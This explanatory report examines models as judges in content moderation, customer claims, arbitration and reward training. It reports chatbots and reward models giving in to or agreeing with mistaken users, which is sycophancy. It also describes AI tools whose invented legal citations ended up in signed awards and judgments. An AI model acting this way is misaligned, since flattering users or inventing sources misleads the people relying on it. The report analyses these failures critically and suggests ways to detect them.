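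Platforms must also publish accuracy figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports to use a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. In the table, precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violating content that the system caught.

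| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of the violations, presumably because almost all posts break no rule and the system correctly leaves them up. YouTube's recall of 0.15% seems too low to measure the same thing, especially since YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements. The figures also cover all automated moderation, not just language models. Trujillo and colleagues found many other inconsistencies and advise caution when comparing platforms.

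### Why reversal rates mislead

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally. The rate varies widely between platforms. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tabulates the platforms' own reports, gives 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube in the second half of 2025.

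It would be natural to conclude that YouTube makes fewer mistakes, but the numbers can't show this, because only some users appeal. Let $e$ be the share of removals that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and $a_r$ the share of rightly removed posts whose authors do. If the platform decides every appeal correctly,

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

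Suppose 10% of removals are wrong. If half of the wronged users appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform reverses 53% of the appeals. If it makes appealing easier and those shares rise to 80% and 40%, it reverses only 18%, with the same number of mistakes. A similar effect may partly explain YouTube's low reversal rate. In the same six months, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints.

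The number of reversals is more useful than the rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, treat it as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If $R$ is the number of reversals and $\varepsilon$ the share of them that didn't correct a real mistake, then the number of wrongful removals $F$ satisfies

$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$$

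Enough reversals on appeal can show that a platform missed its accuracy target, regardless of who chooses to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, aims for at most 3% (30,000) to be wrong, and reverses 47,000. It has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform met its target, because wronged users may not have appealed, or the platform may have rejected good appeals.

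Published totals such as TikTok's are a poor basis for this check. The blog's figures imply about 7.1 million reversals, or 2.8% of the 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative, while TikTok's precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of removals were wrong. The two figures seem to conflict because they cover different decisions. The precision figure is for automated removals, while complaints can also come from people whose reports TikTok rejected. Agarwal and colleagues say that a mismatch of this kind is the most likely explanation when such a check fails, and that investigators should rule it out first.

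### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to run an internal complaints system. Article 20(6), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers only decisions on complaints, so it doesn't stop a model from making the original decision alone. It also doesn't specify how much the staff must do, so a person who approves hundreds of a model's draft decisions an hour may count as a supervisor but would catch few of its mistakes.

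Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, explains that users can challenge removals, suspensions and demonetisation, as well as decisions to leave reported content online. The body's decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith.

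One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. Where its staff could review the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions: 52% for removed content, 63% for content left up and 35% for suspended accounts. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. Including these defaults, users won 88% of cases, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right. Defaults probably also explain much of the blog's figure for late 2025, when 85.5% of out-of-court decisions went against platforms.

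Even the 59% figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because users and campaigning groups choose which cases to bring, and about two thirds of the reviews of content left up concerned alleged hate speech. The results also don't separate decisions by models from decisions by people. But the roughly 2,900 reviewed cases would make a useful test for model judges, since experts outside the platform decided them under written rules.

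### Models and people as moderators

The volume of decisions is the best argument for using models. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630 million records of moderation actions in six months, or about 3.4 million a day. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, and humans could not review every post at that pace.

Uniformity is a more limited advantage. Reddit's volunteer moderators often contradict one another, and a single model could at least apply the same reading of a rule to everyone. But Chance and Chang found large differences between systems, so a user's treatment could depend on which one the platform bought.

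Models can also spare people from reading disturbing posts. Four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, list this as a potential benefit in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They give no measurements, but the benefit follows almost directly from people reviewing less of this material. The remaining staff would benefit less if the models passed them mainly the worst cases.

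The co-chairs also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. People have an advantage when they know the community and can read the whole thread. They can also be held accountable for a decision, which matters to a user who has lost an account. One Meta employee quoted by Harrison Dupré said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help, even for users who know someone at the company.

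Correlated errors are probably the most serious objection. If one of 100 human moderators mistakes a new slang term for a slur, about 1% of the posts that use it are at risk, and a colleague will probably catch the mistake on appeal. A model that makes the same mistake can remove every such post and then reject the appeals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these shared blind spots lower the number of reversals, so a failing appeals process would make the platform's records look better.

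Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reported that Meta had restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate, and had blamed errors in its systems each time. These cases don't show that language models were responsible, or that people would have made fewer mistakes.

A platform can reduce the risk by sending appeals to a person, or at least to a different model, along with the full conversation and the accused user's reply. It should also have people review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, including rejected reports, because users who never appeal may also be losing cases they should win.

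## Customer claims and arbitration

To decide a claim about a missing parcel, a model has to find the facts, apply the contract or the law to them, and choose a remedy. It can get one of these right and another wrong. Suppose the model correctly finds that the courier handed the parcel to a neighbour, who lost it. It must then check whether the contract counts that as delivery. If the contract does not, the model still has to choose between a refund, a replacement and a voucher.

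The model's factual finding, its use of the contract and its choice of remedy each need a separate check. Footage from the customer's porch can confirm the facts, but somebody has to read the contract to see whether the model applied it properly. More than one remedy may be reasonable. A tester who looks only at the final payment could miss a model that refunds the right amount for the wrong reason. These checks are easier if the model writes down its finding, the clause it applied and the remedy separately.

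### When a company judges claims against itself

Pawar, Apte and colleagues note in *DRAssist* (2025) that the company is usually one of the parties in a customer dispute. An insurer that uses its own model to judge claims chooses the model, writes the prompt and keeps the money whenever the model rejects a claim.

This can tilt the outcome even if the model itself has no bias. Suppose a shop's model estimates the probability $p$ that a customer's claim for a £40 refund is genuine. Paying a false claim costs the shop £40. Refusing a genuine one costs the customer £40, but it costs the shop only some goodwill, worth perhaps £10. A neutral judge would grant any claim that is more likely true than false. A shop that counts only its own losses would grant a claim only if

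$$10p > 40(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 0.8$$

Customers whose claims are between 50% and 80% likely to be genuine would then all lose. Swapping names or changing the order of the submissions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shop would treat every customer alike. An instruction to be alert to fraud could have a similar effect, even if the prompt never mentioned 80%. If the courier reimburses the shop for every refund, the shop may instead prefer to please the customer.

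A company may lose little by wrongly refusing a claim, because few customers pursue the matter further. Pawar and colleagues describe a 2019 study that used an online retailer's customer service chats to predict which customers would complain formally to the authorities. About 21,000 of a million conversations led to such a complaint. A company could use these predictions to fix problems early, or to pay only the customers likely to complain.

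They also describe a 2020 study that predicted the outcomes of eBay disputes from details such as the item's price and which party had escalated first. The predictions were meant to help eBay's human agents. Both studies used older machine learning methods, so they are weak evidence about how marketplaces, payment companies and insurers use language models now. Predicting eBay's rulings accurately also wouldn't show that a model can work out which party is right.

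A shop can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing its standard of proof and letting customers appeal refusals to an outside body. Someone who isn't responsible for the refund budget should also review a random sample of refused claims.

### Insurance and domain-name disputes

DRAssist is a prototype that advises a human decision-maker. Pawar and colleagues tested it on 104 motor insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 domain-name disputes from the World Intellectual Property Organization. In a typical domain-name dispute, a company complains that someone has registered a web address resembling its trademark.

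Three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, read a structured summary of each dispute. They named the stronger party, accepted or rejected each side's demands, and rated each argument as strong or weak. The table compares the best macro-F1 achieved by any single model or by a majority vote of the three with the score for random guessing.

| Output | Insurance, best | Insurance, guessing | Domain names, best | Domain names, guessing |
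|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Each demand | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Each argument | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

In the insurance disputes, the best majority vote picked the winner 80% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the insured party. Deciding the demands, which is closer to choosing a remedy, was harder. The best accuracy was 63%, only three points above giving every demand the same answer.

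Pawar and colleagues conclude that it helps to have a model rate the arguments before it names the stronger party. Doing so raised Mistral's accuracy on the insurance disputes from 44% to 77%. But GPT-4o-mini was more accurate when it judged the demands without rating the arguments first (78%, against 70% with the ratings).

All three models favoured the complainant in the domain-name disputes. With one of the prompts, Mistral sided with the complainant in all but two of the 351 cases. The set-up with the best macro-F1, which used Llama, sided with the respondent in only 31% of the cases that the respondent had won. Its accuracy of 72% implies that it sided with the complainant in about 93% of the cases that the complainant had won. A shop whose model had the same bias would refund nearly every honest customer and wrongly blame most of the couriers who had done their job.

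The scores probably overstate the models' ability, because language models prepared much of the test. GPT-4o-mini produced the reference verdicts for the demands and arguments from the official decisions, and was then tested against those verdicts. It scored highest on the domain-name arguments, perhaps partly because it agreed with its own labels. The summaries also came from the official decisions. Pawar and colleagues removed the outcome, but a commission that has already decided a case may describe the facts in a way that favours the winner. The researchers also left out insurance disputes with no clear winner, about 15% of the total.

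Two of the errors that Pawar and colleagues describe arose at different steps. In one case, the summary attributed to the insurer an argument that helped the insured driver. The model reasonably called it a weak argument for the insurer and then picked the wrong winner. In another case, both sides agreed that floodwater had submerged the car but disputed whether the owner had taken the precautions the policy required. GPT-4o-mini found no evidence of carelessness and sided with the owner, while Mistral sided with the insurer, which had won. Pawar and colleagues consider Mistral's reasoning more logical, but it relies on an unsupported assumption that precautions could have prevented the damage.

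### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events. When users contest a result, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens have more votes. In one market worth over $200 million, people bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he wore, so traders disputed only whether it counted as a suit. The token holders settled on "No", and many traders were furious.

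Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether models with web search would reach the same results as these votes. They used 259 disputed markets that had since closed, ran each of five models three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with the final outcome (%) | Same answer in all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
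| Qwen Max | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4 | 86.1 |

Agreement of almost 90% on contested questions may overstate how well the models judge disputes, because they may have been able to look up the answers. The researchers told them to search only for information from before the vote, but nothing else kept later pages out. A model could have found a news report about the payout, or an old page updated after the vote. A better test would restrict the search to an archive that ends before the vote, or collect the models' answers while the dispute is still open.

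Wen and colleagues also don't report how well a model would have done by always answering "No". The reference verdict is a community vote weighted by money, so a model that disagreed with it about the suit wasn't necessarily wrong.

The models were poor at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. Given only the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o only 40%. This is a reason to doubt that a shop could find the weak points in its refund policy by having a model read it. The shop would probably learn more by looking at which claims customers contest.

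### Evasive answers

Parties often avoid a question without lying. If the shop asks whether the driver left the parcel at number 14, the courier might reply, "Our drivers always photograph the door." That suggests a yes but doesn't commit the courier to one.

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) examined how well models understand such answers. The researchers collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. People rated how much each answer in part of this material helped or hurt the witness's side, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with theirs. Larger models came closer to the human ratings. Reasoning models often did worse, especially at detecting when an answer had hurt the witness, and they had trouble with witnesses who contradicted themselves.

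In the paper's opening example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified safety reports. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one. GPT-4o called the answer evasive and said it increased her risk of losing. According to the paper, the answer was evasive but helped her, since it implied a denial that she could later take back.

However, GPT-4o's suspicion may not be a fault in a judge. The study measured whether models can tell how an answer serves the witness, but a judge needs to know whether the answer is true. An evasive reply is often a fair reason for some doubt. Recording the courier's reply as a statement that the parcel went to number 14 would be a more serious error. The shop could have its model list the questions each party has left unanswered, then ask each question again and request a yes or no.

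### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the resulting award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The AAA and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) said that experts also labelled examples to refine it.

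Both sides must agree to use the system, which then works as follows:

1. The parties file their claims and documents.
2. The AI arbitrator summarises each side's case, and the parties check the summary.
3. It analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

The second step is a good safeguard. If the system listed an opponent's argument as the insurer's own, as happened in DRAssist, the insurer would object. But the parties check only how the system has understood their submissions, not its reasoning, so the human arbitrator has to catch any mistakes there.

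The system had issued no award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use it. Agreement may be especially hard once a dispute has begun, because a party that owes money has little reason to want a faster decision. In 2026 the AAA still described the tool as limited to two-party construction disputes decided on documents, and expected to expand it later in the year. Milo described it similarly in late September in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). It is unclear how many awards, if any, the system has issued since March.

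The advertised savings are therefore projections. According to Quinn Emanuel, the association estimates savings of 35% to 45% in cost and at least 20% to 25% in time. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) gives 30% to 50% in cost and 20% to 35% in time. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* cites a forecast by the association that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The midpoints of those ranges imply a time saving of about 44%, well above the other estimates. Measuring the savings would require finished cases, preferably compared with similar ones that a person decided from the start.

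The association also offers a simulator that predicts an outcome from only one party's submission. If a claimant and a respondent each used it, it might predict a win for both, much as the models in *ELEPHANT* often cleared both narrators.

### A Canadian award that relied on invented cases

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) because, in its view, the arbitrator had handed the decision to an AI tool. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

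A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a Montreal health authority for a period before its first resident arrived, when it said it had beds ready but was not paid. Their agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the care home did not give notice until August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

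A Quebec court can't overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The judge noted that a higher court had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, so the arbitrator's conclusion may well have been right. But the arbitrator had supported it only with an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to check the result, and it ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

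The Quebec Superior Court gave reasons beyond the fake citations. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. The court also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks and translators if they keep control of the reasoning. The court added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

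The evidence for delegation was indirect. Invented citations show that nobody checked the sources, but the arbitrator could have read the file, reached a conclusion and then used a tool to write the justification. The court's view of reasons only partly answers this objection, because an arbitrator who decides first and delegates the writing has still done some of the deciding. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance when an award contains no such obvious errors. As models invent fewer cases, an arbitrator could delegate just as much without any sign of it in the award.

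### *FJL v TGO*

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned a divorced father who wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father pursued an appeal. The judgment contained about a dozen wrong citations and quotations, including a citation to a case that didn't exist. The mother's lawyer had not supplied any of them.

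All three judges who heard the father's challenge upheld the order. Two found it correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman wrote that if a machine had really made the decision, this would have violated the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing. Opperman then reconsidered the request under the real law and reached the same result as the others.

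Milo calls this the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world. But it is one judge's view, and the court did not find that the situation it discusses had happened, so it has less force than the Quebec decision. Opperman accepts the use of AI for summaries, research, editing and drafting help, provided the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for it.

Opperman also quotes a much stricter ruling from July 2026, in which India's Supreme Court held that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of invented material entered into it, whether or not it affected the result. The Quebec court, by contrast, weighed how serious the failure was and how much it probably influenced the award. The Indian rule is easier to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it could force parties to repeat an expensive case over a fake citation that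 made no difference.

Milo describes an older South African case that may be a better guide for the AAA's system. In 1999 Milo, then an arbitrator's assistant, wrote the first draft of an award on the arbitrator's instructions, and the arbitrator revised it substantially. The losing party objected, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role and the arbitrator had made the decision. Parties who opt in to the AI arbitrator have also agreed to its role. But Milo wrote his draft after hearing the arbitrator's views, while the AI arbitrator produces a draft for the human arbitrator to react to.

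### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and those used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. According to the Act's introductory text, alternative dispute resolution is covered only when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and a human must make the final decision. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside the category.

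A tool like the AI arbitrator would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if an arbitration body used it in the EU. A shop's refund model probably wouldn't fall into the same high-risk category, because a shop handling its own complaints isn't a dispute resolution body. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation planning such a system should check which date now applies.

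### Whether human review repairs a flawed draft

The case for systems like the AAA's depends heavily on the arbitrator who reviews each draft. A draft has no legal force until the arbitrator signs it, and the arbitrator has the full file, knows the law and can change anything. On this view, errors in the draft do no harm because the arbitrator will correct them before they affect anybody.

This is true only if the reviewer finds the errors. Let $e$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and $h$ the share of right drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

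$$e(1-c) + (1-e)h$$

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong drafts lowers the error rate to 5.8%. One who corrects only 10% raises it to 10.8%, which is worse than no review.

There seems to be little evidence about which of these reviewers is more realistic. In its launch statement, the AAA-ICDR promises that human arbitrators will revise drafts if needed, but it gives no figures on how often they do. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may drift into approving what the system writes. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The warning is plausible, but Gorer offers no measurements from arbitration. The Quebec award shows that a human arbitrator can sign a text full of invented sources, but it reached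 the court because the review had failed, so it can't show how often reviews succeed.

Even a published rate of changes to drafts would be hard to interpret. A rate of 3% could mean that arbitrators correct every error in a system that is right 97% of the time, or that they catch only 15% of the errors in a system that is right 80% of the time. To tell these apart, the association could plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its arbitrators find. It could also have a second arbitrator decide some cases without seeing the draft and compare the results.

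An arbitrator can look up a citation in a minute. But if a summary leaves out the one email in which the builder admitted the delay, it may still read well, and the arbitrator will notice the gap only by reading the whole file. That takes much of the time the system is supposed to save.

As a compromise, the arbitrator could read the main documents and write down a provisional view before opening the draft. GPT-4 graded maths answers better when it solved the problems first. No one has tested whether working in this order would help arbitrators as much, but comparing their provisional views with their final awards would show how often the draft had changed their minds.

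## Verdicts used to train models on long conversations

When a developer trains a chatbot on a model judge's verdicts, a mistake the judge keeps making can change how the chatbot responds to everyone who uses it, whereas an arbitrator's mistake affects the parties to one case.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a kettle. The chatbot correctly says 30 days, and the customer insists it is 60. In one version of the conversation, the chatbot apologises and agrees. In another, it quotes the rule and repeats its answer. The developer shows both versions to a model judge and asks which is better.

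### How a verdict becomes a reward

A model judge can replace the people whose choices train a reward model. The chatbot produces two versions of a conversation, the judge picks the better one, and the reward model learns to score such versions higher. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies.

The reward model generally learns its scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each version has a score $r$, and that the probability of the judge preferring version A to version B depends only on the difference between their scores:

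$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the judge's actual verdicts as probable as possible. Some developers skip the reward model and use the judge's verdict as the reward, which is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

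### Why long conversations are harder to judge

A judge comparing two answers to one question has only those answers to assess, but in a ten-turn conversation an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the chatbot looks up the wrong kettle in its second reply, its next eight replies may give sensible advice about the wrong product. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that models gave wordier answers as the conversation grew longer. But models given an accurate history answered the final question better than models given the question alone, so errors in the history caused much of the damage.

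The user's requests also change. In *Amulet*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the purpose of each turn, such as asking a question, giving thanks or complaining. In conversations with at least four user turns, the label changed from one user turn to the next about 73% of the time. A judge therefore has to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

Another problem is deciding which turn deserves the credit or blame. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, clinicians agreed fairly well about the chatbot's final reply, with a kappa of 0.64. When they labelled every turn of the same conversations, kappa was about 0.03, or almost no agreement beyond chance. The researchers dropped their plan to measure how performance declined from turn to turn.

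A single verdict on a whole conversation avoids that problem, but it can reinforce bad replies along with good ones. If the chatbot is excellent for nine turns and gives in on the tenth, the conversation may still beat a mediocre rival, and training will then reinforce all ten replies. Splitting the conversation up doesn't necessarily help. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests one method in which the judge compares snippets and the conversation with more winning snippets wins. A conversation with nine winning snippets would still win even if the chatbot gave in during the tenth. The study also scores a baseline that always picks the longer transcript, which helps show whether a judge is doing more than rewarding length.

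### When the user and the assistant disagree

The kettle conversation is a dispute between the user and the assistant. The judge has to decide whether the assistant should have kept its answer, which depends on who was right and on what the user said. If the user had linked to a page promising 60 days for Christmas orders, the assistant should have changed its answer.

Tests of user pushback often don't require the judge to decide whether the chatbot was right to give in. The judge in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* receives the claim that the user is pushing and, where there is one, the right answer. In *SPINE* (2026), the judge also compares each reply with the user's claim and the correct one, and scores it from 4 if it rejects the user's claim outright to 0 if it adopts that claim unconditionally. The judge separately records whether the correct claim still appears, because a chatbot can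 drop it without endorsing the wrong one. These are good ways to detect that a chatbot gave in, but a judge used for training often has no answer key, so it must also work out whether giving in was right.

The verdict can depend on which turn the judge reads. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 models discussed debatable topics with simulated users. When the users asked directly for an opinion, the share of answers matching the user's side rose from 22% to 71% over the conversation. A judge that saw only the first reply would get a very different impression from one that saw only the last. Since the topics were debatable, agreeing with the user by the end wasn't always a mistake.

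Dialogic deference might make a judge favour the version in which the chatbot gives in. GPT-4o-mini accepted the same answers less often when they were labelled "LLM" than when they were labelled "User". A judge that does the same with a transcript will find the customer's "60 days" slightly more believable because a person said it, and so reward the chatbot for giving in and apologising. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on pairs of conversations.

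There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. The label test used one small model and single answers, and a judge that can read the shop's rule can decide without relying on either speaker's word. The judge also sees both versions together, which made most of the models tested by Kim and Khashabi harder to sway. A developer could test the hypothesis by relabelling "User" and "Assistant" as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B" and checking whether the judge prefers the apology less often.

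Shapira and colleagues found that, on a large minority of questions, public reward models gave higher scores to replies that agreed with a mistaken user than to replies that didn't. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake. A model judge would avoid that particular conflict of interest.

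### What a 55% preference can do

A slight preference for giving in can have a large effect. Suppose the chatbot is right in every dispute, but the judge prefers the yielding reply in 55% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is

$$r_{\text{yield}} - r_{\text{hold}} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Developers normally train a chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. In the standard formulation, training maximises

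$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's reply probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much that movement costs. It is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the earlier formula for preference training, so a penalty strength of 0.1 means that $\beta$ is 10. If $p_0$ is the original probability of yielding and $p$ the probability after training, the best solution is

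$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times e^{0.20/0.1}$$

The last factor is about 7.4, so a chatbot that originally yielded half the time (odds of 1 to 1) now yields 88% of the time (odds of 7.4 to 1).

The result depends heavily on the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the chatbot would yield 55% of the time, matching the judge's preference, but with $\lambda = 0.05$ it would yield 98% of the time. The result also depends on how often the chatbot originally yielded. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a chatbot that started at 1% would rise to only 7%.

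The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the judge's preferences perfectly and that training finds the best solution, and neither is quite true. The least realistic assumption is that all yielding replies earn one score and all firm replies another. Suppose one firm reply in ten is so well explained that the judge prefers it to yielding 99% of the time, but the judge prefers yielding to the other nine 60% of the time. The judge then prefers yielding in 54% of all pairs, yet training would push the chatbot towards the well-explained firm reply. The overall percentage is therefore not always a reliable guide to the direction of training.

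Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the effect exactly. They haven't tested this version, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The correction is hard to apply because the developer has to know when the user is wrong, which is what the judge was supposed to decide.

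### Random errors and one-directional errors

A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of what a model will learn from its verdicts. For example, two judges might each compare 1,000 pairs of conversations. In 100 of the pairs, the user wrongly challenges the chatbot, and the reply that stands firm should win.

The first judge makes random mistakes in 30% of pairs of every kind. It still prefers the firm reply in about 70 of the 100 disputes, so the reward favours holding firm by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The second judge is right about all 900 other pairs but prefers yielding in 55 of the 100 disputes. It therefore trains the chatbot to give in, even though it is 94.5% accurate overall, compared with 70% for the first judge.

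Random errors shrink the reward gap without reversing it, as long as the judge is right more often than not, and the developer can compensate by collecting more comparisons. Collecting more doesn't correct errors that all lean in the same direction, because they don't average out. A judge with such errors does the most damage if the reward model can recognise these disputes, which seems likely, since an apology after a challenge is easy to spot.

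When a judge's verdicts are used to train a chatbot, the judge's errors count as random only if they are unrelated to anything the chatbot can change about its replies. If a judge errs whenever a reply sounds confident, its mistakes may look random to a researcher, but the chatbot can learn to sound confident. Training then produces more of the replies that the judge gets wrong, so an error rate measured before training can be far too low.

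Elasky and colleagues point out that wrongly approving an answer teaches flawed reasoning, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward.

### Tests of judges on long conversations

*Amulet* reports, by conversation length, how often judges correctly predicted which of two final replies the dataset marked as preferred. The table compares GPT-4o with INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, on the three datasets with enough long conversations.

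| Dataset | GPT-4o, 4+ user turns (%) | GPT-4o, 7+ user turns (%) | INF-ORM, 4+ user turns (%) | INF-ORM, 7+ user turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | 75.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Nectar | 75.8 | 79.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | 57.6 | 53.3 | 67.4 | 66.1 |

Longer conversations were not consistently harder, though the comparison is weak because the first group includes the second. The columns for the two judges aren't directly comparable because GPT-4o got credit only if it picked the right reply in both orders, while INF-ORM scored each reply separately. Random guessing would score 25% under the first method and 50% under the second. Asking GPT-4o to label the purpose of each turn before judging raised its accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three of the four test sets and lowered it by 2 points on WildFeedback.

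Length in words has a clearer effect on some judges. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight judges on long documents and reasoning problems. Most did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), but at 4,000 tokens all four were right less than half the time. The paper calls this no better than random choice, but malformed output probably explains part of the result. The judges often ignored the required answer format, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, which random guessing would almost never produce.

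Later models do better but still make many mistakes on dialogue. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on choosing the better of two sets of running notes that an AI system had kept on a long text or conversation. On the 800 dialogue pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 68% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 67%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the notes. When both sets had led to the right final answer but one had skipped updates, Opus 4.5 picked the better set 84% of the time with one note-taking system and 46% with another. Developers who shorten conversations before having a model judge them should therefore test the judge on the shortened versions.

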